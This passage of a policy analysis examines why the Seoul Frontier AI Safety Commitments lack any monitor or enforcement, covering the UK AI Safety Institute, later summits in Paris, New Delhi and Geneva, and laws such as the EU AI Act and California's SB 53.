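According to AGORA's copy of the commitments, details too sensitive to publish may go to home governments or an "appointed body", which the signatories did not name. The twenty signatories have six home governments: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Even if every company reported faithfully to its own government, no government would hear from more than eleven of them.

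The signatories set no reporting date after the Paris summit of February 2025. They created no secretariat, no complaints process, and no procedure for removing a company that broke its pledges, so a company could ignore all eight paragraphs and stay on the UK government's list.

The governments also did not take responsibility for the pledges in their own documents. In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced by the Australian government, leaders support the "operationalisation" of an older code for AI developers, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, but only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without taking responsibility for them. The ministers who met the next day accepted a role in setting up rules for frontier AI, but only "in our respective jurisdictions".

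Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, came closest to making a demand. In the UK government's press release, he said the hosts "expect companies to implement effective safety measures" from design to use. He also hoped that companies would build networks with the AI Safety Institute, but he did not say who would check whether they had done either.

### A testing institute without powers

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, was the obvious candidate to monitor or enforce the pledges. The UK government launched it in November 2023 with a promise to make sure that AI developers "are not marking their own homework when it comes to safety".

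The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, describes it as "not a regulator" and says it would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute would not certify any system as safe, and it would share information with companies on a voluntary basis. The government hoped the institute's tests would give early warning to officials and companies, who would then make their own decisions.

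These limits predate the Seoul commitments by six months, so the drafters knew that the institute could not enforce the commitments. They also had reason to doubt that companies would always keep voluntary promises to it. Computer Weekly cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers who had agreed to give the institute access to their models before release had not yet done so. Because the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access, it could lose that access by publicly naming those that break their promises.

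The institute did organise one checkpoint, a November 2024 conference hosted with GovAI where companies gave detailed updates on their safety frameworks (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*). This is the nearest thing to an official review that the Seoul commitments have had. Because it took place three months before the deadline, it could encourage companies to finish their frameworks but could not record which ones failed to.

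The institute has since moved into the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The page mentions research, testing and safeguards, but not company pledges.

### No review in Paris

The Paris summit was the natural time to check whether companies had kept their pledges, because the signatories had chosen it as their deadline. Three weeks before it, Dennis and colleagues urged governments to make the summit series the main international forum for tracking the commitments. Under their proposal, companies would update the other participants on their frameworks, and regular public scrutiny would push them to keep their commitments. The researchers thought securing the old promises might matter more than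 getting new ones, since asking for too much could drive governments away.

The French hosts had other priorities and renamed the event the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as a shift from safety to adoption. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul. Campos had a professional interest in the omission as the founder of SaferAI.

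Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who also took part, gives a similar account in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* He writes that the participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. At least some companies were therefore willing to talk about their frameworks, but no government had asked them to account for themselves on the main stage.

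The Paris summit's final statement praises the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and says "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), but it does not record which companies had published a framework. Ministers had said in Seoul that they aimed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before Paris. The statement contains no such thresholds, and the governments' deadline, like some of the companies', passed with little notice.

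Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the British government objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, signed. Britain maintained the list of signatories and could still have published an account of who had met the deadline, but it did not, and private trackers did so instead.

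### New Delhi and Geneva

A year later, the main summit text no longer mentioned Seoul or its pledges. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" only in general terms. Eighty-seven countries endorsed it, including the United States, China and the UK. This was broader support than any earlier summit text had won, but the declaration was easy for governments to agree on because it did not ask anyone to report anything.

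The New Delhi summit also produced new company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they covered sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI in under-represented languages. They did not explicitly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. The pledges' aims are worthwhile, particularly for India, but the summit series now had a second set of voluntary pledges before anyone had officially checked the first.

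The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity, and promoting its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither is a review of company pledges, though a review could fit under the second. The Swiss government also wants to set up "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, which the summit series has lacked.

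Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, has some of the means to try to review compliance with the pledges. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations with a budget of nearly six million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Two signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based there, so if the host did the reviewing, it would have to review its own companies.

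The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow after sixteen months. Dennis and colleagues thought an interval of six to nine months might suit a technology that changes this fast. Reviews held only at summits would now miss many model releases.

### Which explanations hold up

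Some of the usual explanations for why no body monitors the pledges rest on documentary evidence, and others are inferences. A monitor could list what each company has published, judge whether those documents are good enough, or punish companies that break their pledges. A reason for leaving out penalties may not explain why there is no monitor to keep a list.

The best documented explanation is that the science is immature. Ministers in Seoul made the same point as the companies' preamble when they wrote that they needed more data on some risks. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the thresholds had no agreed, precise definition. Inspectors need some shared standard to judge whether a threshold is in the right place, so this was a good reason not to grade frameworks in 2024. However, checking whether a company such as IBM has published a framework does not require advanced science.

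The hosts' public statements suggest that they wanted a wide sign-up. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it "a world first" to have so many leading companies from different parts of the globe agree to the same commitments, and the press release stressed that both America and China were represented. Such a wide range of companies would have been hard to bring under a joint inspectorate. China did not sign either of the governments' documents in Seoul, so Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, would have had to answer to a body with no Chinese members. Reporting to home governments avoids this problem, but no single body then sees every company's reports.

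Time pressure probably contributed too. The drafters had less than seven months after Bletchley, and the meetings in Seoul were mostly virtual, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A monitor would have needed a budget, staff and rules on who could see what. Haste can explain the May 2024 text, but it doesn't explain why governments added no monitor in the two and a half years that followed.

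The lack of a treaty explains the missing penalties, because no government can fine a foreign company for breaking a promise that has no legal force, but it does not explain the missing reports. The Hiroshima code is also voluntary, yet on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the OECD opened an online tool where companies could report how they follow it. MLex named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google among the Seoul signatories taking part. The tool collects only companies' own accounts, but it gives outsiders one place to look and makes a missing report easier to notice.

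The explanation that best fits later events is that the Seoul commitments depended on a series of summits with a different host each time, while the Hiroshima code had the OECD and its permanent staff. Dennis and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that the series had no settled schedule, scope or method of choosing hosts. Each new host inherited promises that other governments had arranged and could change the summit's focus, as France did within nine months.

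Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that steering the Indian summit back to safety would be a mistake because it would mix issues that are better understood separately. He preferred dedicated channels for security risks. Campos and Touzet relayed a proposal for two tracks at each summit, one of them for frontier AI, and suggested a new forum if that failed. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of nuclear power, which helped create a forum for discussing nuclear governance during the Cold War. Either plan would give the Seoul commitments a permanent venue, which matters more at first than legal powers.

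Resistance from governments is well documented, but mostly from later years. Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts that the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit he was not there to talk about AI safety and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. He also cites a Times report that Washington had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement does refer to the UN, and the United States did not sign it. Perrigo reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

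This opposition matters because most of the signatories are American. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces a global conversation. Vance and Kratsios's opposition explains why adding a monitor has become harder, but not why the May 2024 text lacks one, since an earlier American administration was in office then and signed both of the governments' main documents in Seoul.

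Britain's reluctance to impose binding rules predates the Seoul summit. In the foreword to its response on AI regulation, the UK government had called for an approach "agile enough" to keep up with the technology. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson praised the voluntary ones and gave no date.

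There is no public evidence that companies refused a monitor in Seoul, and several welcomed accountability in principle. IBM's Christina Montgomery spoke in the press release of "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability", and David Zapolsky of Amazon agreed that companies should be transparent about how they honour their global commitments. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework at the French summit, but Inflection had not published one by December 2025.

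Companies have opposed some binding rules since then. OpenAI, for example, lobbied against California's SB 53. This makes it plausible that they preferred a pledge without monitoring, but it does not show that they blocked monitoring.

These explanations do not account for the lack of an official list of the companies' frameworks. In February 2025, British officials had just updated the page of signatories, and they could have added a link to each company's framework the following week. This would not have required a treaty, settled science or permission from Washington, and METR was already doing it. The simplest inference is that ministers did not want to embarrass companies whose cooperation they valued. The minister's answer to Parliament about Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided any judgement on Google's compliance, which is consistent with that inference but does not prove it.

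### The case for starting with a pledge

Few of the people who praised the commitments in 2024 thought they would be enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and saw the voluntary commitment as an important step towards an international system for governing AI. In the same statement, he said that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

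Others supported the pledges as a first step. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, expected them to inform policymakers, speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, pointed out that governments could not see enough of frontier models to assess them, and liked that the text left room for change. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

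These predictions have held up fairly well. The public can now compare twelve frameworks, and legislators in California and Brussels wrote rules around the same kind of document. The Seoul commitments deserve only part of the credit, since three companies had frameworks before the summit, but the nine published afterwards gave regulators much more material to draw on.

Governments may stop at voluntary pledges instead of going on to binding rules. The British ministry illustrated this risk when it answered Computer Weekly's question about mandatory rules by citing the voluntary deal. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that the Paris summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul pledges into requirements to test systems before release and share the results. The summit did not do this, and the binding rules came from individual governments instead.

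### Laws and an accord with oversight

Four laws and one political agreement now cover some of the same ground as the Seoul commitments. None of them enforces the commitments themselves.

| Instrument | Who checks, and what a breach can cost | What they check | Seoul signatories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office; since August 2026, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models | Any that offer such models in the EU. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in 2025; xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined |
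| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Whether a large developer publishes a framework, follows it, reports critical incidents and describes its compliance honestly | Probably at least Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Published frameworks, adherence to them and incident reports | Probably the same group |
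| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside auditors hired by the company, from 2028 | Compliance, including protection for whistleblowers | Large developers, so probably the same group |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company; no legal penalty | Internal controls and safety practices | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |

California's law, which holds a company to the framework it wrote, is the closest to the accountability pledge. It makes the company's promise enforceable, but the company still decides what the framework says and, to a large extent, how to interpret it, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

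The EU goes further, because the AI Office can ask whether a company's risk assessment is good enough, not just whether the company followed its own plan. The duties in the Act apply even to companies that don't sign the voluntary code, so a company such as Meta, which declined to sign, has to show in some other way that it complies. The public gains less than regulators do, because only the AI Office is sure to see the frameworks.

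Illinois will require the independent checks that the Seoul signatories left optional. The value of these checks will depend largely on how independent the auditors are, since the developers will choose and pay them.

The White House accord most resembles the Seoul commitments, because both consist of promises that companies made to a government and that have no legal force. It is stronger on internal governance, since the six companies agreed to an outside auditor and a board committee, neither of which the Seoul text requires. The Associated Press reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. Even an overseer with no power to demand documents or impose penalties would be more than the Seoul commitments have, but companies could ignore that person with little consequence.

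The main weakness of all five is limited coverage. Each applies only to companies that are large, sell in a particular market or chose to sign, so the developers already under the most scrutiny fall under several. Magic and Inflection AI are probably too small for the American state laws. Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Naver, Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute face the EU's rules only if they offer sufficiently capable models in the EU.

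Suppose OpenAI and Z.ai each released a dangerous model without the assessment they promised in Seoul. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI if the company's own framework required the assessment, and the EU's AI Office could investigate if OpenAI offered the model in Europe. If Z.ai released its model only in China, neither authority would probably have jurisdiction. The Chinese government could act under its own laws, but it has never signed up to the Seoul process, and no other signatory or government would have a formal way to object.
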